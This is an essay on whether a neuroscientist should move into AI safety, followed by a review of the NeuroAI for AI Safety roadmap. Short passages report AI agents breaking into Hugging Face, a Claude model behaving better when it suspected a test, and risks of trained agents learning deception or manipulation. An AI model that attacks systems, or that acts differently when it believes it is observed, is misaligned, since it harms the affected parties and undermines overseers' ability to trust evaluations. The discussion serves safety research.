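Ignoring small probabilities consistently is difficult. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous number. The game is clearly worth playing, yet each outcome is improbable enough to ignore. Similarly, Kosonen points out that the chance of extinction in any particular hour is tiny, but the total over all hours may be large. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, she discusses a version of discounting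 that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. It avoids this problem, but someone who followed it could end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. One of his arguments starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of success has fallen to one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas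 similarly prove that every theory of uncertain prospects either accepts such gambles, sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or denies that "better than" carries over in this way.

Wilkinson also distrusts the feeling that a small chance is worth nothing. He cites research in which many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. A neuroscientist who feels that a 1 in 690,000 chance might as well be zero could be making the same mistake.

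Monton also argues that people live only once. A gambler who could repeat a good bet forever would eventually profit, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-million bet until it wins. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about one's own life. He thinks it has less in ethics, because many people make such choices and some of their gambles will succeed. That reply works better for a thousand separate charities than for AI risk, because safety researchers are all working on the same event. If 5,000 of them together lower the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4.5%, their combined work still has only a 1 in 200 chance of preventing one.

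### Whether one researcher's chance is like a mugging

Fanaticism is a principle about prizes that can grow without limit, but the neuroscientist's calculation involves at most 8 billion lives. She can therefore reject fanaticism and still prefer a 1 in 690,000 chance of saving everyone to saving 24 lives. Accepting fanaticism wouldn't oblige her to move to AI risk either, since it implies only that some prize would be large enough to justify the gamble, and that prize might be larger than 8 billion lives.

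*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay defending expected value, mentions two other peculiarities of a mugging: there is an adversary, and the probability seems made up. The mugger raises his offer after hearing Pascal's odds. The neuroscientist faces no such adversary, because nobody adjusts the world's population to make AI safety look attractive. But the neuroscientist's probability depends partly on a guess about how much of the risk the research can remove. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence often can't determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that people sometimes have good reason to treat such a probability as zero.

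This is a fair objection to trusting the figure of 1 in 690,000, but it gives little reason to replace it with zero. The catastrophe itself isn't very unlikely on most estimates. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is more than ten times Buffon's threshold. One researcher's chance of preventing it is small because thousands of others share the work. If she thinks there is an even chance that safety research achieves nothing, her estimate only halves.

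Voting also offers a small chance of a large benefit. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting, which few people consider fanatical. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that a single vote had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Under the middle inputs, the neuroscientist's chance of averting a catastrophe in a year is about 1 in 46 million. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, one vote is worth $500 to the country in expectation, which is a good return on an hour spent voting.

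The comparison is imperfect because polls give the voter's estimate a basis in data and a vote can't count for the other candidate by accident. The sacrifices differ even more. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this point about seatbelts, another example that defenders of expected value cite. A driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, so routinely wearing a belt protects against a considerable risk with almost no effort. That doesn't show that people would or should make any sacrifice at all for one-in-a-million odds. Under the favourable inputs, thirty years of safety research would give the neuroscientist about a 1 in 23,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. Elections and seatbelts show that she can sensibly take such a chance into account, but not how much of her career she should give up for it.

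### Attitudes to risk

Even someone who takes every probability seriously may care about how a gamble spreads its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk among four main challenges to standard expected utility theory. Lara Buchak developed one of the best-known alternatives, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To value a gamble on her theory, a person starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes the formula is:

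worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk (both letters meant something else in the formula for expected lives). If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is averse to risk and values an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody the same as saving 0.5² × 100 = 25 people for certain. The expected value of that chance is 50 lives.

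Suppose the neuroscientist applies r(p) = p² to what happens to the world, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. The chance of the good outcome, in which 8 billion people survive, is then 0.95. If her work cuts the risk by one in a million, that chance rises to 0.950001, and the weight on the good outcome rises from 0.9025 to about 0.9025019. That increase of 1.9 in a million is worth 15,200 lives, compared with 8,000 under expected value. Aversion to risk makes safety work count about 1.9 times as much because it makes the worst outcome less likely.

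Now suppose she applies the same function to the difference she makes. At worst she changes nothing, and at best she has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people. Squaring that chance gives one in a trillion, so the work is worth 0.008 lives, a million times less than its expected value.

This way of counting also greatly reduces the value of neuroscience, because most research helps no patient. If a year in the laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a treatment that saves 24,000 lives, its expected value is 24, but its risk-weighted value is 0.024. That is three times the value of the safety work, but both are worth less than paying for bednets, which can save a life for a few thousand dollars. A scientist who judged her career by this standard would leave the laboratory for a clinic or a well-paid job that let her donate money.

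*On the Desire to Make a Difference*, by Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, argues that benevolence is at bottom a desire for the world to be better, which can conflict with a desire to be the one who makes it better. When combined with risk aversion, the desire to make the difference oneself can lead a person to choose an option that gives the world a worse range of possible outcomes. It can also lead a group to a result that every member considers worse than one they could have reached.

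For example, suppose 5,000 people each choose between doing a year of safety research and saving one life for certain. If they all did the research, they would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.5%, which is worth 40 million expected lives. Each person's average chance of averting the catastrophe is one in a million, so with r(p) = p² each values their own year of research at 0.008 lives and chooses to save the one life. Together they save 5,000 people. But if they applied the same function to the group's combined 0.5% chance of averting the catastrophe, they would value the research at 200,000 lives and choose it instead.

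Kosonen uses a similar case to argue against ignoring one's own small chance of making a difference. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. She suggests that people should consider what they can achieve together, and estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000. A reader commenting on *Summary*, a digest of her argument, objects that someone who cares only about people's welfare should compare the options she actually has, and the neuroscientist can't choose for 5,000 other people. But this objection doesn't justify ignoring her own small contribution if she cares how the world goes. Her work alone improves the world's prospects by one part in a million, so she has reason to count it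 without considering the group's probability.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that anyone but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value consistently across a long series of choices, and that single choices should follow that policy. The argument is persuasive for a doctor who makes thousands of small decisions, but less so for a scientist, who changes career once or twice. Even if each year of a thirty-year career is a separate bet with a one-in-a-million chance of success, all thirty will almost certainly fail. Wanting one's working life to achieve something visible is ordinary and may be a good reason to choose one career over another, but the neuroscientist shouldn't mistake it for concern about the people an AI catastrophe would kill.

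### When the direction of the effect is unknown

All these calculations assume that safety research lowers the risk. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) deals with choices where people can't tell whether the total effect is good or bad. Helping someone across the road, for example, may change which children strangers later conceive, and one of them could become a tyrant or a great doctor. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and the helper can ignore these possibilities because they are equally likely and cancel out. Complex cluelessness occurs when there are definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria affects population size, which could help or harm later generations in ways that researchers have studied without agreeing.

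Safety research looks like a complex case, since a method that might prevent a disaster might also speed up AGI or give regulators false confidence. Suppose the neuroscientist estimates that her work has a one in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, but her evidence supports any chance from 0.5 to 2 in a million that it causes one. The expected effect of her work then ranges from 4,000 lives saved to 8,000 lost. Under one permissive rule for such cases, she may choose any option that is best on at least one probability consistent with her evidence. Moving and staying both qualify, so the calculation no longer obliges her to do either.

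One reply is that she should act on her best guess anyway, as people do when they bet, insure and vote without knowing exact probabilities. On this view, she should move if her guess even slightly favours it. But another scientist with the same evidence could make a slightly different estimate and get the opposite answer, so her guess is a weak basis for telling a colleague that he must move.

Others point out that cluelessness affects nearly every option. The head of the cortex laboratory would still face it if she stayed, because her study of learning might speed up AGI. The dementia biologist faces less of it, at least if he counts only the effects on patients and not all the later effects of longer lives on pensions, politics and population.

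Some philosophers therefore propose setting aside the effects that nobody can judge to be good or bad and comparing the rest. For the dementia biologist, that leaves a clear benefit to patients and little to weigh against it. The proposal is attractive, but it could also excuse neglecting any problem complicated enough to have risks on both sides.

In a 2020 talk, Greaves herself leaned towards work aimed directly at the long-term future, such as reducing the risk of extinction, because people may be able to predict its long-term effects better than those of ordinary charity. This argument gives some reason to think that preventing a catastrophe is good, but it doesn't show that a particular job would prevent one. The neuroscientist can partly address that problem by preferring jobs whose likely harms are small, such as testing models rather than training them.

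### Duties she already has

A laboratory head has obligations to particular people, and those obligations don't depend on how many lives a new job might save. For example, a third-year doctoral student may have chosen the laboratory because of her. If she leaves, he may lose a supervisor who understands his project and can recommend him for his next job. She owes him either enough time to finish or a successor who can take over his supervision, and he should have a say in which.

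Patients have a stronger claim, particularly if they have taken risks for the research. Second Sight, which made electronic retinal implants, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them. In 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that more than 350 people had received the company's implants and that some could no longer get them repaired. A neuroscientist who runs a trial of brain implants shouldn't leave until somebody competent has agreed to look after the participants, for years if necessary.

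Duties to a funder are easier to meet. The US National Institutes of Health usually awards a grant to a university, which can replace the project's leader with the agency's approval. The scientist can give notice, hand over the work or return the money, but she mustn't quietly spend a grant for epilepsy research on AI safety.

Animals can't release anyone from a promise. If six macaques have already spent two years with electrodes in their brains, leaving the recordings unanalysed and unshared would waste what they went through, and another laboratory might repeat the experiment on six more. That is a good reason to analyse the data and make them available, unless publishing them would be dangerous. But it doesn't justify starting a new experiment just because the laboratory has always worked with monkeys.

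Most of these obligations are temporary, so they usually justify delaying the move rather than refusing it. Suppose she takes eighteen months to see the student through and close the trial. With a fit of 1 and the other inputs at their middle values, the delay means about 520 fewer lives saved in expectation, equivalent to a 1 in 15 million chance of averting the catastrophe. A strict maximiser might leave at once, but most people would think badly of someone who deserted a patient for that chance. A research field that depends on trust will also suffer if its members break their word whenever they calculate that doing so has higher expected value.

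### What she may do and what she must do

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known argument that the neuroscientist must move to AI risk. It holds that a person who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so, as a passer-by ought to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond even if it ruins his clothes. Averting the death of everyone is important enough, and under the favourable inputs the expected gain is hundreds of times the expected loss. But the passer-by can be nearly sure of saving the child. Applying the principle to the neuroscientist requires the further assumption that a tiny chance of preventing a harm creates the same duty as preventing a proportionally smaller harm for certain. Everyone who is averse to risk, or who ignores small probabilities, disputes that assumption.

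The duty would also be hard to confine to careers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint, claiming that the brewery is developing a vaccine that could save humanity and is about to lose its electricity. The descendant thinks the stranger is lying, but the future of humanity is at stake and the beer is cheap. The stranger warns him that he will face the same problem every waking moment, since he must always do whatever seems least likely to lead to extinction. A neuroscientist who thinks expected value obliges her to change jobs would have trouble justifying a holiday on the same grounds, unless it helped her work better.

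Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own projects more weight than an impartial observer would. On his view, someone who has spent twenty years studying memory doesn't need to prove that this is the best use of her life. But the extra weight is finite. If she multiplied the value of her own work by ten, its 24 lives would count as 240, enough to outweigh the 170 lives of the middle case but not the 11,500 of the favourable one. Scheffler gives no number, so reasonable people can disagree about how much extra weight is allowed.

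Some work on the theory of risk also supports leaving the matter open. Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that the intuitions against fanaticism conflict with very plausible principles, but that a positive case for fanaticism needs more doubtful ones. He suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should allow incomplete preferences. A person with such preferences ranks neither the long shot nor the smaller, surer good above the other, and may choose either. *On expected utility, part 2* is more favourable to expected utility but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the theory requires people's choices to be consistent with one another but doesn't determine which trade-offs are worth making.

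She may not know which of these views is right. One approach to moral uncertainty is to treat theories like possible states of the world, and to weight how strongly each favours an option by her confidence in that theory. Suppose she is 20% confident that she ought to maximise expected lives and 80% confident that she may do as she likes. Only the first view gives her a moral reason to choose between the jobs, so on this approach she should move. But if the stakes were high enough, she should also move at 1% confidence, or at one in a billion, which is the problem of fanaticism again, applied to theories. An alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates might settle on one day a week of safety work, or on moving after the student has graduated.

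If the theorist's fit is 2 and she thinks the middle inputs are roughly right, she may reasonably move. She doesn't have to refute Monton first, since his threshold is far below her chance of averting a catastrophe. Saying that she must move requires much more. One would have to show that she should be neutral about risk, that her work is more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, and that her projects and promises don't outweigh the difference. The demand is easiest to defend for a postdoc between contracts who has no students or patients, would enjoy the new work about as much, and has been offered a safety job with little risk of speeding up AI. It would be wrong to demand this of the dementia biologist halfway through a trial.

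## What neuroscience can offer AI safety: the Amaranth Foundation's roadmap

A neuroscientist might be able to work on AI risk without leaving brain research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes eight ways to do this in a roadmap of about 100 pages for practising neuroscientists and AI safety funders. Patrick Mineault leads neuroAI work at the Amaranth Foundation, a New York philanthropy that funds research on longevity and the brain. He previously worked at Meta on systems for typing by thought, according to The Transmitter's *Patrick Mineault*.

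His 14 co-authors come from universities, the Allen Institute and several smaller research organisations, and they thank James Fickel, Amaranth's founder, for his support. Some of them would benefit if funders followed the plan. For example, it recommends investing in cheaper brain mapping, and co-author Andrew Payne works at E11 Bio, which develops the technology. This doesn't discredit the plan, but its cost forecasts deserve some caution.

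The Amaranth Foundation's roadmap sorts safety problems using a scheme that DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means a system behaves acceptably when it meets unfamiliar inputs, including ones an attacker designed to fool it. Specification means it does what people meant, not just what they said. Assurance means people can check what it is doing and notice when something goes wrong. Better specification or assurance might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Better perception would hardly have helped, because the agents already understood their surroundings well enough to carry out an attack.

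| Proposal | What researchers would build or measure | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Networks that predict how neurons respond to images or sounds | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Models of an animal's brain activity and behaviour, placed in a simulated body | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Neuron-by-neuron simulations based on wiring maps and recordings | Simulation |
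| Develop better cognitive architectures | Modular programs that reason and decide as people do | Simulation, assurance |
| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | AI models trained partly on recordings from people | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Agents that learn skills in roughly the order in which animals evolved them | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | The goals that the brain's learning serves | Specification |
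| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Tools for finding out how a network produces its output | Assurance |

"Simulation" here means reproducing a mind along with whatever makes it safe, which would help with all three problems. The original version, from November 2024, had seven proposals. The April 2025 revision includes the evolutionary curriculum by Anthony Zador, who co-wrote the essay about dominance with LeCun.

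One objection is that people are not very safe, since they fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. The roadmap accepts this and proposes copying only the useful parts, such as reliable perception and the ability to work out what others think. But understanding what people think also makes it easier to deceive them, so even the useful parts may be dangerous in a system with bad goals.

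### Copying how the brain sees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an AI system makes a mistake. Mineault's essay for The Transmitter shows a photograph of his chihuahua that a network classifies correctly. After he adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the network confidently labels the dog a microwave. Language models have similar weaknesses, and so does KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person.

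The best defence so far is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on altered images. The most robust networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. Mineault and colleagues suggest finding out how the visual system avoids the problem.

The method starts with a sensory digital twin. To build one, researchers show a mouse thousands of images while they record from thousands of neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. They then train an artificial network to predict the responses. The network's core processes the image the same way for every neuron. A separate readout for each neuron weights the core's output to predict how strongly that neuron will fire. Researchers can run far more experiments on a good twin than on a mouse.

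The authors pooled ten studies to estimate how much recording this takes. They found that accuracy followed the formula:

accuracy = σ(a log t + c)

Here accuracy is the share of a neuron's predictable activity that the twin predicts correctly, t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve reaches 80% after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later visual area. A single session with current probes lasts 3 to 4 hours at most, but pooling data across animals can reduce the recording time needed from each one. One group trained a shared core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With that core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave the same accuracy as 76 minutes without it.

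So the twins are feasible, at least for images like those the animal saw during training, but that doesn't make them robust. The roadmap reports no known case of anyone training a network only to imitate neural recordings on a large scale and then attacking it. The evidence on robustness comes from networks that learned to classify images with some help from neural data.

In one experiment, researchers recorded 188 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which macaques use to recognise objects, while the animals viewed 2,880 images. They trained a network to name the objects and to make its internal activity resemble the recordings. When attacked with images altered to fool it, the network was up to 20.9% more accurate than the same network trained without the neural data, and up to 11.1% more accurate on an unfamiliar set of photographs. Another group used 8,000 neurons from mouse V1 and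 gained 22.5% on images with random noise, an easier test because nobody chose the noise to fool the network. A third group put a fixed first stage modelled on macaque V1 in front of a standard network and gained 37.1% under a strong attack.

All these gains are over ordinary networks, which have no defence. For a fairer comparison, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which an adversarially trained network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. With the smallest training set, a student network that learned only the right answers reached 45% accuracy under attack. One that also copied the teacher's internal activity reached 62%, but plain adversarial training reached 68%. Combining copying with adversarial training added at most another 1%, which a developer could get by roughly doubling the computing. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of copying shrank and then disappeared as the researchers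 added noise to the teacher's activity. Real recordings are noisy, although a good twin could filter out some of the noise.

The roadmap concludes that neural data have only a narrow direct path to making AI more robust, and that there is more hope in new algorithms that a better understanding of vision might inspire. This work would probably speed up AI capabilities only modestly. In the roadmap's simulation, copying the teacher also made the student better at classifying unaltered images, so some of the gain was capability. That would help makers of driverless cars and robots, but it is unlikely to bring AGI much closer, because image recognition isn't the main thing today's systems lack. The safety gain is also modest if the feared catastrophe comes from a system that sees well but pursues the wrong goal.

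### Simulating animals and brains

An embodied digital twin would imitate a whole animal. Researchers would train a model on neural recordings and behaviour to predict what the animal does next, connect the model to a simulated body, and train it further in a virtual world. In one early step, a group trained a network to move a simulated rat's body like real rats move theirs. Activity in the network resembled activity in the circuits that control movement in real rats.

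The roadmap's proposed measure of success is an "embodied Turing test", in which judges watch an animal's behavior and try to tell whether it is virtual or real. Building a virtual mouse that passes would take far more data than exist. About 100,000 hours of neural recordings are freely available, by the roadmap's count, but ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, contribute more than 94% of the single-neuron data in the main public archive.

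The safety argument is that only a few of the many possible systems that could act intelligently would be safe for people, and that brain data and a body would steer training toward those few. Mineault and colleagues say this premise needs careful examination, and they see a clearer benefit for neuroscience than for AI safety. The virtual rat shows that copying movement can reproduce some brain activity. It provides no evidence about safety, and a model that behaves like a rat in every recorded situation may still behave differently in a new one. However, robotics companies would be interested in a controller that moves a body as skilfully as an animal does.

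To build a biophysically detailed model, researchers would map every neuron and connection, measure or infer how each type of cell responds, and simulate the result. Fly researchers have done a simple version of this by connecting very simple model neurons according to the fly's wiring diagram. Their simulation reproduced known features of how the fly's brain controls feeding and grooming. But simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 realistic mammalian neurons takes about 500 hours on a single processor core.

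Cost is the greatest obstacle. Mapping a whole human brain with electron microscopy would cost an estimated $20 trillion to $59 trillion, and the upper figure is about two years of US economic output. Most of the money would pay people to correct errors in the tracing, which would take 300,000 to 1 million person-years for a mouse brain alone. E11 Bio and others hope to avoid this work by giving each neuron a molecular barcode that a light microscope can read. The roadmap estimates that if barcodes remove the need for manual correction, mapping a mouse brain could cost $7 million, after an initial $10 million for equipment. The roadmap says that these difficulties have made detailed models unattractive for the next seven years or so, but that the new microscopes are a reason to reconsider them. Emulating a human brain, the eventual goal, would also carry risks.

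### Programs that reason as people do

A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents the world, reasons about it and decides what to do. Six of the roadmap's co-authors, four of them from the research organisation Basis, propose building one from data on human behaviour. They would train one model to predict what people do in a wide range of tasks. A second model would write a program that explains the behaviour, and a third would run the program's reasoning with limited computing power, as a person has to. Because the program would consist of separate modules, an inspector could test the part that predicts consequences separately from the part that chooses actions.

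The plan needs large behavioural datasets, a great deal of computing and a new programming language that would take about as much engineering as PyTorch, the software many AI researchers use to build neural networks. Its proposers are optimistic, saying the technical risks are mostly independent and have standard remedies. Independence isn't very reassuring if the plan needs all three parts, because three parts with even chances of success would have only a one in eight chance of all succeeding.

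Part of it already exists. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than earlier cognitive models did. But an inspector would need to know how people reach their decisions, which accurate predictions don't show.

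This proposal carries a serious risk of making AI more capable. It recommends studying tasks that people do much better than AI, because those tasks reveal what human minds have that machines lack. If the work succeeds, machines will get better at those tasks. The roadmap itself describes the goal as systems that are "qualitatively safer and more capable" than today's. AI developers may also close the gap without this research. The roadmap's leading example was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that language models then could not solve as well as people. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model had scored 97.5% on the original version. If machines can do a task as well as people, studying it also reveals less about what makes people safe.

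### Finding the brain's goals

A loss function is the quantity that training a network minimizes, such as the number of images it mislabels. Some neuroscientists think the brain's learning also has goals of this kind. If researchers could identify those goals, engineers might give the safer ones to an AI system and leave out aggression and the desire for power.

One way to look for the brain's goal is to train networks on different goals and see which network best matches brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues report discouraging results. Scores on nine visual datasets in Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well models match the brain, have barely improved in six years, while AI models quickly mastered most other benchmarks. In a language study, researchers compared a network trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. Both predicted the brain activity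 of English speakers listening to podcasts equally well, even though the listeners spoke no German, so a good match doesn't reveal the brain's goal.

Another method uses dopamine neurons, many of which signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Researchers could try to work backwards from this signal to what the animal finds rewarding. Young songbirds learn a standard by memorizing their tutor's song, and their dopamine neurons fire more when their own attempt sounds better than expected. Human tastes and values may develop in a similar way, but scientists know much less about the circuits for affection, parental care and social recognition than about those for food.

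Many natural rewards weaken once an animal has had enough. A thirsty person values water highly but stops wanting it after drinking enough. An AI system with a similar drive would gain less and less from making more paper clips, which might prevent the disaster in Bostrom's example. But it might still go to great lengths to make sure it never ran short of them. The roadmap also describes Steven Byrnes's more specific plan for using the brain's innate drives, but does not evaluate it separately.

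Spillover depends on which goals researchers find. A drive to care about others would do little to help a machine prove theorems, but the goal that lets the cortex learn from so few examples could help a great deal. The head of the eight-person laboratory is studying something close to that second goal. Calling both projects "inferring the brain's loss functions" makes her work sound safer than it is.

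In Zador's evolutionary curriculum, AI agents would learn skills in roughly the order that animals evolved them, from movement through foraging and social life to tools and language. He also wants to imitate how a genome of about one gigabyte produces a brain whose wiring might take 10¹⁵ bits to describe. Such a small genome can hold only general rules, and he expects a similar limit on AI to prevent "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make. His example is a network that labels a cow on a beach as a camel because of the sand.

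He illustrates the value of going in stages with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination means checking 2²⁰, or about a million, paths. Four known waypoints split the search into five parts of four choices each, leaving at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 paths to check. But this works only if researchers already know the waypoints and can tell when an agent has reached one. Nobody has such a list for intelligence, let alone safe intelligence.

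Zador hopes that agents with this history would be easy to "domesticate", as dogs were, because they would share basic social behaviour with people. But dogs became friendly through thousands of years of selective breeding, and chimpanzees, which share more of our evolutionary history, make dangerous companions. The curriculum's stage of competition between predators and prey could also teach an agent to deceive and attack. The other promised benefits are learning from less data, coping with new situations and acting independently over long periods. AI companies want all of these, so this proposal probably has the most spillover of the eight.

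### Training AI on brain recordings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses judgements that show what a person preferred but not how they decided, and a model can learn to please people without learning why they were pleased. Brain recordings made while someone thinks might supply some of this missing information. The roadmap suggests using these recordings for things people cannot easily explain or may not report honestly, such as moral judgement, trust and the intention to deceive.

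The clearest success is in speech. Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models on brain recordings of people listening to stories, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. The models then more closely matched brain areas that deal with meaning, and they became more capable at tasks such as recognising speech and telling types of sentence apart. Another group ran an experiment closer to safety, fine-tuning language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions, and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues think there may have been too little data.

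Whether more data would help depends on how much information a recording contains. The roadmap compares brain-computer interfaces by how many bits per second they can transmit. It sets a target of 10 because a range of human actions convey no more than that, though speech conveys about 39. Electrodes inside the brain reached 13.3 bits per second in one test of decoding speech, and fMRI reached 7 in decoding text. Functional ultrasound, which its authors hope to improve, reached less than 0.1.

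These rates come from people using a device to communicate, so they are only a rough guide to the value of recordings for training. At 10 bits per second, a volunteer who spent 50 hours in a scanner would produce about 225 kilobytes of data, as much as the plain text of a short novel. Participants in one project spent about that long watching six seasons of *Friends*. Asking the volunteer questions for 50 hours would be much cheaper. The roadmap likewise says that brain data must either cost less per bit than behaviour or contain something that behaviour can't reveal.

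Behavioural data have worked well so far. In one experiment, researchers asked people which of several images were most alike and used their answers to fine-tune vision models. The models then grouped objects more as people do, learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar images. Learning from fewer examples is also a capability, but a psychologist could run the same kind of study on moral judgement without surgery or brain scans.

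The Foresight Institute has invited proposals for some of the more ambitious versions, including fine-tuning AI on neural and behavioural data and building "lo-fi" brain emulations that imitate human thinking without copying the brain's full structure. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* also supports simulated modules for functions such as empathy. The institute asks applicants to show a clear path to safer AI, but a module that detects how people feel could be as useful to a manipulative chatbot as to a considerate one.

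### Looking inside AI models

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a neural network produces its output. If they succeed, they could check whether a model is lying or mistaken, and perhaps correct it. For decades, neuroscientists have studied networks they did not design, and many of their methods also apply to artificial ones.

Work on curve detectors shows how closely AI interpretability can resemble neuroscience. Researchers studying an image classifier looked for artificial neurons that responded to curved lines. They searched for the images that excited each neuron most, then drew curves of different angles and sharpness and measured its response to each. Neuroscientists use the same procedure to find what a cell in the visual cortex prefers. The AI researchers were also able to write their own version of the circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main features of the original.

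Most neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. The roadmap cites estimates that between 0% and 35% respond to a single concept, depending on the model and the criterion. Sparse coding can help with this problem. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe natural images using as few active units as possible, and the units came to resemble cells in V1. Interpretability researchers use a similar method, the sparse autoencoder, to represent a language model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. A feature is usually easier to interpret than a neuron.

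In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from a version of Claude. One became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. When researchers held that feature at a high level, the model brought almost every conversation back to the bridge. This showed that the feature influenced the model's behaviour, which is much harder to establish for a group of neurons in a living brain.

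Later results are more mixed. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* reports that a simple linear classifier did better, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Neuroscientists have long used similar classifiers to decode what a person is looking at from brain activity, so the older of two methods borrowed from neuroscience worked better. Anthropic later found a practical use for features. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found internal activity related to the model's suspicion that it was in a test. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that ordinary testing had made it look safer than it was.

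Mineault and colleagues make fairly modest claims about what neuroscience can still add to interpretability. They think interpretability may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights, and that neuroscience could now benefit from ideas developed in interpretability. A neuroscientist who moves into the field will no longer need some hard-won skills, such as implanting electrodes or estimating activity hidden by noise, because an AI researcher can read every connection in a network, repeat an experiment exactly and change any unit at will. Methods for recurrent circuits, in which signals loop back, also fit language models poorly, because transformers process each piece of text in a fixed series of layers.

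Experimental judgement carries over better. Someone who has spent years recording from the cortex knows that decoding a signal from an area doesn't prove that the brain uses it there, and that damage to one part can disrupt a behaviour controlled elsewhere. Neuroscientists also have reason to be cautious about their own tools. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods to a simulated computer chip running three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the others, so a careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. The methods revealed little about how the chip worked, though engineers understand it completely.

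Interpretability research has some spillover into AI capabilities, since a developer who knows why a model fails can fix it and sell a better one. But most of its direct uses are in checking and correcting existing systems, and it doesn't require discovering how the brain learns.

### Whether the path is differential

The authors describe their proposals as a possible basis for "a differential path forward", which would advance safety faster than capability. They say they preferred approaches that help safety without "drastically increasing capability". The abstract of Mineault's Devcon talk, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, makes a similar claim by linking the field to d/acc, the idea that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack.

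"Not drastically" is too weak a standard. In the earlier calculation with middle inputs, a year of work does net harm if its spillover raises the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 900,000. A small gain in capability could raise it that much, though this would matter less if the same work brought a larger gain in safety. The roadmap discusses feasibility in detail, including recording times and budgets, but it doesn't estimate how much each proposal would help AI developers. Of the eight proposals, interpretability has the strongest case for helping safety more than capabilities. The curriculum and the cognitive architectures have the weakest, because their safety benefits are supposed to come from building more capable systems.

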